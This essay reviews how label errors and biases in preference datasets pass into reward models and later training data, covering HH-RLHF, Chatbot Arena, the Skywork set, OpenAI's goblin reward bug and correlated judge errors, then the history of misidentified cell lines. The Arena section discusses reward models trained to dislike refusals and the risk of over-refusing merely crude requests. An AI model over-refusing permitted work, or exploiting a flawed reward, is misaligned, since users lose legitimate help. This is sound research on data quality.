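Recent work often replaces PPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In its usual form, GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's scores, so shrinking every score by the same factor has little effect. But if the reward model scores worse answers above better ones, GRPO can still reinforce the worse answers.

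Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, tested GRPO with flips that were more likely for some answers than for others, depending on the predictions of a separate reward model. They trained one reward model on the corrupted PKU-SafeRLHF labels as they stood, and another with a correction based on a small set of clean labels. Each then trained two policies, which the team scored on three safety tests:

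| Policy | Training | HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Uncorrected | 0.665 | 0.287 | 0.595 |
| Qwen3-8B | Corrected | 0.794 | 0.515 | 0.750 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Uncorrected | 0.522 | 0.399 | 0.463 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Corrected | 0.696 | 0.582 | 0.575 |

The differences are large and all in the same direction, so label errors in a reward model's data can affect the behaviour of a policy trained with GRPO. The comparison did not include a policy trained on fully clean labels, so it is unclear how much of the damage the correction undid. The labels also marked single answers as "safe enough" or not, and a reward model trained on pairs of answers might be affected differently.

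### What a reward model learned from HH-RLHF

Flipping labels at random shows the effect of real errors only if those errors are also random. To learn how real labels affect a model, researchers have to examine one trained on them. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two small reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. One was trained on three datasets and the other on the same three plus HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo marked every answer in HH-RLHF for 19 features, such as harmlessness, helpfulness, eloquence and positive tone. A regression then estimated how many points each feature added to the reward score when the prompt and the other features stayed the same.

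Adding a single dataset, HH-RLHF, corrected the sign of the harmlessness feature, which went from −0.85 points to +2.09. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a harmless answer would have beaten an otherwise similar harmful one 30% of the time without the dataset and 89% of the time with it. Eloquence, which nobody had meant to reward, fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

The second reward model still disagreed with 26% of the human labels in HH-RLHF, although it had trained on them. Among the pairs where GPT-4 Turbo rated one response above the other, it agreed with 86% of the labels that both reward models agreed with, but only 34% of those that both disagreed with. Many of the labels that both disagreed with may therefore be mistakes that the second model did not learn. This would happen if errors are scattered and the rest of the data outweighs them.

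But a reward model of 435 million parameters may also fail to learn correct labels. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in 73% of the pairs, so there was often little to learn. The regression also doesn't separate correct labels from wrong ones. *SEAL* is therefore weak evidence on whether errors pass into reward models, though it leans towards the view that scattered errors mostly don't.

The study found one unintended sensitivity. When a language model reworded 1% of the pairs, agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Changes in tone were the only measured cause. The odds of a wrong ranking rose by 12 or 13% if the chosen answer became less positive or the rejected one became more positive.

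### Votes against refusals in Chatbot Arena

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on concentrated errors. The team wanted to find out what a dataset rewards without deciding in advance what to look for. For each pair of answers, they converted both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and subtracted one from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses data in terms of a few features at a time, on these differences. It learned 32 features for each dataset, with about four active in a typical pair. A language model described each feature in words, and a regression measured how much the feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, allowing for length.

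In the votes from Chatbot Arena, the strongest effect was that refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered the chance by 14 points. A developer who mixes the two datasets therefore combines labels with opposing preferences about refusal, and the result depends largely on how many pairs come from each.

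Movva and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the Arena votes and tested it on RewardBench 2. It got 8.9% of the safety questions right, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Random errors can lower accuracy only to the level of guessing, so the model must have consistently preferred wrong answers, as it would if it had learned a reversed feature.

Next, the team flipped the labels of the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, while accuracy on everything else stayed within the margin of error. The paper's summary reports this as a 37% gain in safety, but it is a gain of 37 percentage points in a reward model's accuracy. The team did not train a policy to see whether its behaviour improved.

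The 1,000 pairs with flipped labels were probably a few percent of the training set at most, since the two Arena releases that the team used contain roughly 240,000 comparisons before filtering. Like the imaginary citation pairs, they had a large effect on one trait and almost none on the average.

Strictly speaking, these pairs weren't mislabelled, because the voters did prefer the answer that complied. The labels are wrong only if a developer uses them to teach a model what is safe. Some of the refused requests were merely crude, such as a comic script about a cartoon character's indigestion, and many people would think the refusal was the worse answer. Flipping the labels may have replaced the fault of complying with unsafe requests with the milder one of refusing crude ones.

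The same votes are used to train models and to rank them, so the test shares the faults of the training data. When the team recalculated the Arena ranking with the 1,000 labels flipped, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and passed Gemini 1.5 Pro. A reward model that had learned to dislike refusals would have looked better on the original votes than on the corrected ones.

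A reward model can learn something wrong even when all the labels are correct. In Community Alignment, a dataset of human choices among answers with different values, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 34 points. The examples suggest that annotators rightly rejected answers that brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant, such as when someone asked what to wear to a formal event. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices might still learn to mark down any mention of sustainability, even in answers to people who asked about it. Movva and colleagues raise this as a risk but did not test whether it happens.

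### How far noise is harmless

Shen and colleagues call all four of their datasets extremely noise invariant, and there is theory to support them. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove that DPO and several related methods will rank almost all new pairs correctly as long as the flip rate stays below

½ − C × ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N)

where N is the number of training examples, γ measures how tightly the examples of each kind cluster together, and C is a constant. As N grows, the last term shrinks and the tolerable flip rate approaches one half. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 cuts the required safety margin about eightfold. If the two kinds of example are hard to tell apart, γ is small and the data needed rises steeply.

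The proof covers a simplified setting, with single-token answers and a short training run, and it concerns only how answers are ranked, not how far apart their scores are. Its main assumption is that flips are independent of content, or at most more common where the preference is weak. Under that assumption, the claim that noise is mostly harmless looks sound for reward models at flip rates up to about 30%, particularly if the developer uses them only to pick the best of several answers. The claim understates the harm to policies trained with DPO, which lost 5 to 9 points at a 20% flip rate in the experiments by Wang and colleagues.

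Some annotator errors, such as clicking the wrong button, probably meet the assumption that errors are random. Many others don't, because a conversion bug affects particular scores, a hurried annotator is swayed by length or confidence, and voters on a public site dislike refusals. For these errors, the overall error rate is a poor measure of the harm to a trained model. A dataset with 20% of its labels flipped at random can be safer to train on than one with 1% flipped, if the 1% all concern dangerous requests.

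The harm from errors already present in public datasets is harder to estimate. Wang and colleagues found that, without any added errors, a loss function corrected for flipped labels raised DPO's win rate on the TL;DR summaries from 72.2% to 86.3%. Much of that gain may have come from a better-behaved loss function rather than from undoing wrong labels, because IPO, an older variant of DPO that does not account for a flip rate, reached 86.5% on the same data.

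Stable test scores like those of Notus don't rule out a reversed feature, because a small one could leave the scores unchanged. Detecting it requires testing the feature separately, on pairs whose labels come from a different source.

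## Errors passed to later datasets and shared between models

Developers use trained models to make new training data, so a fault learned from one preference dataset can end up in another. A reward model's scores can become the labels in a new dataset, and a policy can generate the answers that a later judge compares. Developers also merge datasets into larger ones, which copies any errors in the original pairs.

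### What each route does to an error

Merging datasets dilutes the errors in each one. *RLHF Workflow* combined ten public datasets with a total of 848,965 pairs, 40% of which come from UltraFeedback. A fault in 3% of UltraFeedback's pairs would therefore affect 1.2% of the mixture. Dilution helps less if the fault concerns one kind of answer and the other datasets contain few examples of that kind.

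When a reward model labels a new dataset, it can remove random errors in the data it was trained on but make systematic ones worse. Developers usually mark the higher-scoring answer as chosen, however small its lead. Randomly flipped labels usually leave the better answer ahead, so the reward model labels it as chosen every time. But if a systematic error made a worse kind of answer win 55% of comparisons, the reward model always labels that kind as chosen, and the next model gets no labels favouring the better answer. Real reward models are less consistent from pair to pair, so both effects would be less complete.

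Preference data can miss a policy's faults when the policy writes the answers being compared. *RLHF Workflow* describes a common loop in which the current policy answers new prompts, a reward model labels the answers, the policy trains on all the pairs collected so far, and the cycle repeats. If the policy invents a source in both answers to a prompt, the comparison can't train it to stop, because the preferred answer has the same fault as the rejected one.

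### From UltraFeedback to the Skywork set

The Skywork 80K set is a good case to trace because the teams involved published what they trained on. Its main judge was ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. ArmoRM predicts 19 ratings for an answer, such as helpfulness and verbosity, and a small gating network weights the ratings according to the prompt.

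| From | To | How the influence passes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | UltraFeedback | Rated the answers | Documented |
| UltraFeedback | Reward model from *RLHF Workflow* | Largest set of training pairs | Documented |
| That reward model | ArmoRM | Supplied the network that reads the text | Documented |
| UltraFeedback | ArmoRM | Trained the layers on top | Documented |
| ArmoRM | Skywork 80K | Labelled and selected most pairs | Documented |
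| Skywork 80K | Later reward models | Served as training or seed data | Documented |
| One wrong score in UltraFeedback | A wrong label in Skywork 80K | Through what ArmoRM learned | Inferred |

UltraFeedback influenced ArmoRM at every stage. Wang and colleagues reused the main network of the earlier reward model unchanged. They fitted a new output layer to ratings from eight datasets, including about 240,000 items from UltraFeedback, and trained the gating network on pairs from ten datasets, of which UltraFeedback was the largest.

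UltraFeedback's chosen answers average 280 tokens (word pieces) and its rejected ones 211, according to *RLHF Workflow*. Wang and colleagues also used the dataset to correct for length. They found that most of ArmoRM's ratings rose with verbosity, so they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each rating, just large enough to remove the correlation on UltraFeedback. A later step in the reuse of a dataset can therefore remove a bias as well as pass it on, at least for answers like those used in the correction.

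ArmoRM's scores then entered the Skywork set through Magpie, the collection of prompts and answers written by Llama models. For each prompt, the highest-scoring of five answers was labelled as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. Liu and colleagues also used the scores to select pairs, ranking them by the average score of the two answers and keeping the top 30% in mathematics and in coding, and the top 10% of everything else. ArmoRM's scores determined both the label and the inclusion of 59,539 of the 81,973 pairs (73%) in the first version. Answers of a kind that ArmoRM overrates are therefore more likely to be labelled as chosen, and their pairs are more likely to be kept.

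Liu and colleagues noticed that answers from the smallest Llama model often scored higher than answers from models with nearly nine times as many parameters. They suspected that ArmoRM was biased, although each model had also written its own prompts, so the small one may have had easier questions. They subtracted 0.1 from every score in the small model's data and 0.05 from every score in the data from the older of the two 70-billion-parameter models. The adjustment changed which pairs were included, and only 42 came from the smallest model. It couldn't correct any labels, because subtracting the same amount from both answers' scores leaves their order unchanged.

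The last row of the table is an inference. ArmoRM learned from UltraFeedback's overall score, the field where a bug turned very low scores into 10s, but Wang and colleagues don't say whether their copy had the bug. *RLHF Workflow* filtered out about 10% of its data, including pairs whose labels conflicted with other fields, which may have removed some of the false scores. The bug also mostly affected empty or off-task answers, which recent Llama models rarely write, so it probably did little harm to the Skywork set. A general tendency in GPT-4's ratings, such as favouring a certain format, is more likely to have reached the set, because it could affect almost every pair.

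### Who used the Skywork set next

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) trained on about 420,000 pairs, of which 80,000 came from Skywork. The training mixture for the 32-billion-parameter model gave the Skywork pairs five times the weight of each of the three other groups, so they made up about 62% of the mixture. If the Skywork set kept its usual proportions, ArmoRM had labelled around 45% of the mixture.

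*Skywork-Reward-V2* used the second version of the set as seed data for a collection of 40 million pairs. Human annotators checked many of the seed pairs and could overrule ArmoRM, which kept some of its errors from being passed on. A later, automatic stage was less strict. If the current reward model's prediction matched a pair's existing label, the pipeline could keep the label without further review. Such a filter catches some errors but lets through those that the reward model has learned. The pipeline also used a second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, which should catch some of the errors that the first one misses.

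*RM-R1* (2025), a third paper that used the Skywork set, reports that in every pair from Magpie Ultra, which makes up about 30% of the data, the rejected answer contained a stray formatting marker of the kind that opens a turn in a chat, while the chosen answer never did. A reward model can rank all these pairs correctly by detecting the marker. Once the model has learned to subtract 5 points for the marker, training on a pair whose answers would otherwise score equally has less than 2% of the effect it had at the start. These pairs were mostly about mathematics and code, and the model would then learn almost nothing about either from them.

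The fault seems to have remained after an earlier repair. Liu and colleagues had removed about 5,000 Magpie Ultra pairs because their prompts overlapped with RewardBench. The roughly 22,800 left make up 30% of the second version, which matches the figure in *RM-R1*. Searching for test questions would not have found the marker, and neither would checking the labels, which could all be correct. *RM-R1* dropped the affected pairs but kept 29,682 from another part of Magpie, so ArmoRM's judgments still influenced its data.

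Nobody has measured how much the marker harmed the models trained on it. The Skywork models still scored well on mathematics and code, so the main harm was probably wasted data.

### Goblins in GPT-5.5's training data

The leading laboratories rarely describe faults in their private data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an exception, and explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later traced much of this to "Nerdy", an optional personality that produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Nerdy responses had about 78 times as many goblin mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

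During training, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. The increase spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion. Some of the models' outputs then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing the two words, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

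OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

This fault came from a reward signal, not a preference dataset. OpenAI mentions reuse in preference data only as a possibility and doesn't measure how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from the reused outputs. But its account documents a reward error reaching a later model's training data. The error was also unusually easy to find, since anyone can search for "goblin". A slight preference for overconfident answers would be harder to find because it isn't tied to a particular word.

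### A map of 430 datasets

*Tracing the Roots* (Li et al., April 2026) is a much broader attempt to follow data from one dataset to the next. It started from 83 popular datasets, traced their sources, then the sources of those sources, and ended up with 430 datasets joined by 971 links.

AI agents did most of the tracing. For each dataset, one agent read the Hugging Face page and looked for related papers, code repositories and blog posts, which other agents fetched and summarized. Another group of agents listed the datasets used to build it, recording how each was used, the supporting evidence and a confidence level. They were told to ignore datasets mentioned only as tests or comparisons. A final agent merged duplicates, matched nicknames to official names and removed impossible links, such as a source released after the dataset supposedly derived from it. People reviewed the low-confidence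 links. Tracing stopped at datasets that had no known source or dated from before 2020.

The method relies on documentation, so it can't find sources that a dataset's makers left out or concealed. When a description was vague, such as "based on" another dataset, the agents had to guess how the source was used or record it as copied directly. The map therefore probably misses some links and describes others wrongly.

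Mathematics datasets had the longest chains of source datasets, averaging 2.92 steps, against 1.05 for general-purpose datasets. Some datasets included the same source by more than one path. For example, open-instruct-v1 included an older collection called Self-Instruct both directly and through Alpaca, and 46.48% of open-instruct-v1 was redundant. An error in a source copied twice also counts twice in training. Redundancy exceeded 1% in 17 of the 83 starting datasets.

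To measure benchmark contamination, Li and colleagues used the map to find suspects and then searched them for exact copies of test questions. They found leaks in 19 datasets. For the Omni-MATH problems in Caco-1.3M, the map shows two routes by which they could have arrived:

| Dataset | Omni-MATH problems | Share of the test |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-Preview (source) | 3,502 | 79.48% |
| Big-Math-RL-Verified (source) | 2,554 | 57.97% |
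| Caco-1.3M (descendant of both) | 1,672 | 37.95% |

These figures are shares of the test, not of the datasets. The leaked problems make up only about one in 800 of Caco's 1.3 million examples, so someone reading a random sample could easily miss them. An exact search also misses reworded questions, so the true figures may be higher.

Test questions that leak into one dataset can pass into several later ones. Open-Platypus contained 564 of the 799 questions in TheoremQA, a test of university-level theorems. Its descendant OpenHermes-2.5 contained 498 of them, and AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, which descends from OpenHermes-2.5, contained 371.

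Li and colleagues also built a new dataset of 570,000 prompts taken only from original sources. It scored higher on two measures of variety than eight established datasets, some of them twice its size. This suggests that repeated reuse narrows what a dataset covers, though variety alone doesn't show that the data would train a better model.

*Tracing the Roots* covers all post-training data, meaning data used after a model has learned to predict text. Nearly all of its starting datasets contain single answers to imitate, not preference pairs. UltraFeedback appears in the results, but because of TruthfulQA questions that its makers added on purpose. The study is good evidence that text is copied between datasets unnoticed, but much weaker evidence about wrong labels. Searching for matching text can find copied questions, but a label produced by a biased reward model has no matching text in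 earlier datasets.

### When several judges make the same mistake

A common safeguard is to ask several models and take the majority view. How well this works depends on whether they err on the same cases. Suppose five judges are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

so the majority errs in 5.8% of cases. If the five always err together, it errs in 20%, and the four extra judges add nothing.

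A similar result holds for averaging the scores of n reward models. Let each model's error have variance s², and let c be the correlation between any two models' errors. The variance of the summed errors is ns² + n(n − 1)cs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

s²(c + (1 − c)/n)

Adding models shrinks only the second part. The first part, cs², is the shared error, and it remains however many models there are. The table shows how much of a single model's error variance is left:

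| Correlation | 3 models | 10 models | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 28% | 20% |
| 0.77 | 85% | 79% | 77% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier work on human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because everyone errs in the same direction when something unlikely happens. The correlation may therefore be lower on tasks whose answers are already knowable.

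Multiple-choice tests avoid that problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

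Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong options are more plausible than others. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the result, because good models would all be marked wrong on the same questions. But Kim and colleagues also found that when one model graded others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. In AI-labelled preference data, a judge prone to the same mistake as the policy can likewise label the policy's wrong answer as the chosen one.

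*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Weak models in the vote may explain part of the gap, but the models that got a question wrong also picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote missed an answer that some model had right on about 14% of them.

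None of these figures comes from reward models, but the eight reward models that Yeh and colleagues used to check HH-RLHF offer a rough comparison. Their sample suggests that in around 3.5% of the dataset, all eight rejected a label that was not a clear mistake. If each model independently rejected a sound label a quarter of the time, all eight would do so in only about one pair in 65,000. The models clearly had some tendency in common, although part of it may have been a reasonable preference on questions with no clear answer.

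In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, filtering new preference pairs by the combined verdict of several strong language models raised the resulting reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while filtering by human annotators raised it by 2.3 points. Errors shared between the language models could explain the difference, but so could each model being a weak judge on its own, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

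Reusing data and models also weakens some of the evidence about UltraFeedback's labels. *Helpful or Safe?* found that ArmoRM and a Skywork reward model each agreed with about three quarters of the labels. But ArmoRM was trained on UltraFeedback, and if the Skywork model was one of the first, ArmoRM had labelled most of its training data. Their agreement with the labels, and with each other, is therefore less reassuring than agreement between unrelated judges would be.

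### Shared data or a shared base model

Two reward models can share a flaw because they trained on the same preference data or because they started from the same base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, provide strong evidence that the base model matters. They tested ten leading reward models, each built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, by having them score single words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement, and those built on Gemma to words about relationships. In one case, two reward models from the same developer were trained on the same preference data, yet the Gemma one ranked "Love" first and the Llama one ranked "Freedom" first.

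The same contrast was present in Gemma and Llama before any reward training. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both, with identical settings and data, including the second version of the Skywork set. The difference appeared again and persisted. The preference data cannot explain it, since they were the same for both models.

The base model doesn't explain everything either. In earlier work by the same group, it accounted for 27% of the variation in how differently reward models ranked words. Liu and colleagues trained two base models on each of two datasets, which allows a direct comparison. These are the scores on Chat Hard, the part of RewardBench with deliberately tricky pairs:

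| Base model | Preference 700K | Skywork 80K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 67.3 | 87.3 |
| Gemma, 27B | 71.7 | 91.4 |

Changing the data moved the score by about 20 points, compared with about 4 for changing the base model, even though the Gemma model was also more than three times as large. The Skywork set includes pairs designed to counter common biases, so data is likely to matter more here than in a typical comparison. Movva and colleagues found an even larger effect when they flipped 1,000 labels about refusals and retrained their reward model.

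The base model probably matters most where the preference data provides little information, as with one-word answers about the greatest thing ever. When many pairs are relevant to a feature, the data can override the base model's tendencies. Identifying the cause of a particular flaw requires the same design as in the table. A flaw that comes from one dataset should appear in both base models trained on it and in neither model trained on the other dataset.

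Comparing models already in use rarely shows whether they share errors because of their training data or their base model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench had a common base model or very similar training data. The two explanations therefore usually predict the same errors.

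## Misidentified cell lines in biology

In the 1960s the geneticist Stanley Gartler tested about twenty human cell cultures that supposedly came from different people, and found the same two enzyme variants in all of them. He concluded that one cancer line, HeLa, had taken over cultures that laboratories were using as throat, intestine and other tissues. Biologists have since developed a cheap identity test, a public register of false lines and rules that make testing compulsory, and they have measured some of the effects of misidentification. Laboratories still use false lines, including some that Gartler tested.

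### How one culture replaces another

The cells in a cell line all descend from one tissue sample, and researchers keep them growing in dishes. Every few days a researcher moves a fraction of the cells to a fresh dish and can share some of the rest with colleagues. Most human cells eventually stop dividing in a dish, but a continuous cell line grows indefinitely. George Gey of Johns Hopkins established the first continuous human cell line, HeLa, in 1951 from the cervical cancer of a patient named Henrietta Lacks. HeLa grew unusually fast, and in the following years nearly every cancer laboratory had it.

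Some misidentified lines are vials with the wrong label. In others, a few foreign cells get into a culture, for example on a shared pipette, and outgrow the original cells. Suppose one HeLa cell lands among 10,000 others, and HeLa doubles every day while the others double every two days. The ratio of HeLa to the rest then doubles every two days, so HeLa makes up half the dish after about 27 days and 99% after 40. Moving cells to a fresh dish doesn't slow this down, because both kinds move in proportion.

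New cultures are the easiest to replace, since they grow slowly and often die out. A contaminant can then win without being especially fast, and the researcher sees a struggling culture suddenly thrive, which looks like success. (Language models contaminated with test questions spread through a similar advantage, except that developers did the selecting by merging the top scorers.)

This probably explains why many scientists in the 1950s reported establishing cell lines from human cancers soon after Gey began sending out HeLa, even though doing so is difficult. Some even reported success with normal tissue, which almost never grows indefinitely. John Masters, a cell line researcher, recalls these reports in the Society for In Vitro Biology's *Walter Nelson-Rees wins Lifetime Achievement Award*.

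### Gartler's enzymes and Nelson-Rees's lists

By the early 1960s biologists could recognize a mix-up between species by looking at the chromosomes, and found that some monkey lines were really human. That method couldn't tell one person's cells from another's. Gartler instead looked at enzymes that differ between people because of inherited variants. Gartler (1968), in *Apparent HeLa Cell Contamination of Human Heteroploid Cell Lines*, reported that twenty human lines all had the same forms of two enzymes, known as G6PD and PGM. (Later accounts put the number of lines at 18 or 19.)

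Most strikingly, all the lines had type A G6PD, which about 30% of African Americans have but which is rare among people of European descent, the supposed donors of most of the lines. Even if the lines had come from 18 separate African American donors, the chance of all 18 having type A would be 0.3¹⁸, or about one in 2.6 billion. Henrietta Lacks was African American, and her cells had type A.

Gartler had first presented the finding at a cell culture conference in 1966. Reactions ranged from disbelief to acceptance, according to Nardone's 2006 white paper, *Eradication of Cross-Contaminated Cell Lines*.

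Type A alone doesn't prove that a culture is HeLa, because another donor could have had it too. Walter Nelson-Rees, who ran a cell repository in Oakland for the National Cancer Institute, added evidence from chromosomes. A new staining method gave each chromosome a pattern of bands, which showed that HeLa had several rearranged chromosomes that normal human cells lack. In *HeLa cultures defined*, Nelson-Rees and Flandermeyer (1976) set out four criteria that together identified a culture as HeLa, whatever its label: the type A enzyme, particular forms of PGM, no Y chromosome, and the set of rearranged chromosomes.

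By his own account, Nelson-Rees published 25 reports between 1970 and 1974 without attracting much attention. In June 1974, *Science* published his study of twenty cultures, nine of which had HeLa's chromosomes and enzyme. Two of the nine were supposed to be breast cancer lines, and laboratories had used them widely to study the disease. According to the Society for In Vitro Biology, he and his colleagues had concluded by the time he retired in 1980 that more than 80 lines were contaminated.

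Nelson-Rees's lists made him enemies, because every false line had a scientist's name attached and accepting the result could mean discarding years of work. O'Brien (2001), in *Cell culture forensics*, remembers derailed careers and discussions that lost all civility, and describes Nelson-Rees as "charismatic, if vitriolic". Nardone thinks that the climate of denial and mockery helped to prevent any profession-wide policy. But some scientists took the news well and told everyone they had sent the cells to. Masters credits this with stopping further misuse of those lines.

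*Absence of HeLa cell contamination in 169 cell lines* (1977) examined 192 lines from human tumours and found the type B enzyme in 169, so those could not be HeLa. Three of the other 23 came from Black donors, which left 20 lines, about a tenth of the collection, suspected of being HeLa. The enzyme test could not show whether the 169 lines had contaminated one another.

### From enzymes to DNA

O'Brien's own group tried to close this gap by combining seven variable enzymes. Two unrelated lines matched on all seven only about 0.4% of the time, but 21 lines make 210 pairs, enough for an even chance of a false match. DNA fingerprinting, which Alec Jeffreys introduced in the 1980s, reduced the chance of a coincidental match to almost nothing, but only experienced molecular biology laboratories could do it reliably.

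In 2001 Masters and colleagues proposed the present standard, short tandem repeat (STR) profiling. At certain sites in human DNA a short sequence repeats several times in a row, and the number of repeats varies from person to person. Each version is an allele. A person has at most two alleles at a site, one from each parent. The test works like this:

1. The laboratory extracts DNA from a sample of the cells.
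2. A copying reaction multiplies the chosen sites. The 2001 version used seven, and some current kits use more than twenty.
3. A machine sorts the copies by length, which shows how many repeats each one contains.
4. The laboratory writes the result as a list of numbers, such as 10 and 12 at one site and 8 and 13 at the next.
5. Software compares the list with a reference profile for the line, often from Cellosaurus, an online catalogue that in 2022 had profiles for more than 8,000 human lines.

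The usual measure of similarity is the Tanabe score:

score = 2 × shared alleles / (alleles in the sample + alleles in the reference)

If a sample has 15 alleles, the reference has 16, and they share 14, the score is 28/31, or 90%. If they share only 6, it is 12/31, or 39%.

Laboratories generally treat two cell lines as a match if they share 80% or more of their alleles. Masters and colleagues chose this limit by comparing lines with known relationships. Unrelated lines shared 20% of their alleles on average and never more than 60%, while 99% of the pairs from known mix-ups shared over 70%. Andrews, Lloyd and colleagues (2024) report in *STRprofiler* that the 80% limit gives the right answer in 98 to 99% of cases. The November 2026 paper *KUSp, a novel oral spindle cell squamous cell carcinoma cell line* still applies it, to a new mouth cancer line. The British testing service NorthGene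 treats scores between 59% and 80% as inconclusive.

A high score does not guarantee a pure culture. *Cell line authentication* (Ralston and Haskayne, 2026) describes a sample of the cell line CHP-212 that NorthGene tested. The sample had all 27 alleles of the reference profile and 11 others, so it scored 54/65, or 83%, which counts as a match. But at eight of the 16 sites it had three or more alleles, too many to come from one person.

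The laboratory then used a formula by Masters that divides the number of shared alleles by the number in the reference profile, so extra alleles in the culture don't lower the score. Both CHP-212 and a lung cancer line, NCI-H1299, scored 100%, because the culture was a mixture of the two.

### What a match leaves open

An STR match shows that two samples probably come from the same donor, but not which tissue the cells came from or which of the donor's lines they are. The colon cancer lines SW480 and SW620, for instance, came from one patient.

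A match can also mislead if the reference profile is wrong. If HeLa replaced a culture before anyone profiled it, the reference profile is HeLa's, and every later sample will match it. The published standard for the test recommends ruling this out by comparing the line with both the original biopsy and a fresh sample from the donor. None of the 32 newly derived cultures that NorthGene received in 2024 and 2025 had been checked this way, and 28 came with nothing to compare them to. No public profile existed for 5.5% of the samples sent for authentication in 2024 and 7% of those sent in 2025.

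A misidentified cell line can go undetected for years if the database lacks a matching reference profile. The *International Journal of Cancer* received a profile for SPC-A1, a supposed lung cancer line, that matched nothing on record. Two years later, the staff searched a larger database and found that the cells were from a liver cancer line.

Cells also change as they grow. Some cancers have a defect that alters the repeats, and cell lines with this defect account for most of the wrong answers at the 80% limit. The standard test uses human sequences, so it misses contamination by cells from other animals.

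Short tandem repeat profiling has a separate version for mice, but laboratory mice are so inbred that unrelated lines look alike. Meurer, Brenner and Weiskirchen (2022) profiled a new mouse line in *Multiplex short tandem repeat profiling of immortalized hepatic stellate cell line*. Its closest match among 77 other lines scored 83%, which would count as the same donor under the rule for human cell lines.

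### ALVA-31 after 2001

The ALVA-31 cell line stayed in use after it was found to be misidentified. Its makers introduced it in 1993 as a new human prostate cancer line, but in 2001 researchers found that it was identical to PC-3, an older prostate cancer line. Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, traced 56 articles that referred to ALVA-31, including 22 published after the discovery. Twenty of the 22 used the cells, and only two mentioned the misidentification. The latest appeared in 2016.

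Since both lines are prostate cancer, the mistake may often have done little harm. It clearly mattered in one study, where the researchers repeated their experiment on other prostate cancer lines to check that the result was not peculiar to ALVA-31. One of those lines was PC-3, so they were comparing the line with itself.

Horbach and Halffman followed two other cases in the same way. They had picked all three at random from the register of false lines:

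| Line | Claimed tissue | Actual tissue | Articles found | Published after exposure | Latest use found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALVA-31 | Prostate cancer | Prostate cancer (PC-3) | 56 | 22 | 2016 |
| Four thymic lines | Thymus | Liver cancer | 69 | 43 | 2016 |
| JCA-1 | Prostate cancer | Bladder cancer | 64 | 18 | 2009 |

Of these articles, 44% came out after the error was public, and only three of the 18 later articles showed any awareness of the problem. Scientists now seem to have stopped using JCA-1.

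### How many papers

Horbach and Halffman also made the best-known estimate of the overall damage. They started with the 451 lines on the register for which no genuine cells were known to survive, and searched in two ways for articles that had used them. For 255 lines, they found the paper that introduced the line and counted every article that cited the paper as probably having used the line. They also searched titles, abstracts and keywords for the names of all 451 lines, within the 25 research fields where such articles were most common. Because names with other meanings, such as WISH and OF, gave so many false hits, they had to narrow or drop 41 search terms.

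Horbach and Halffman found 32,755 articles, a little under 0.8% of the literature on cells. Other articles had cited these more than 500,000 times, excluding self-citations. They describe this as half a million citing papers, but one paper can cite several of the articles, so the number of separate papers may be lower.

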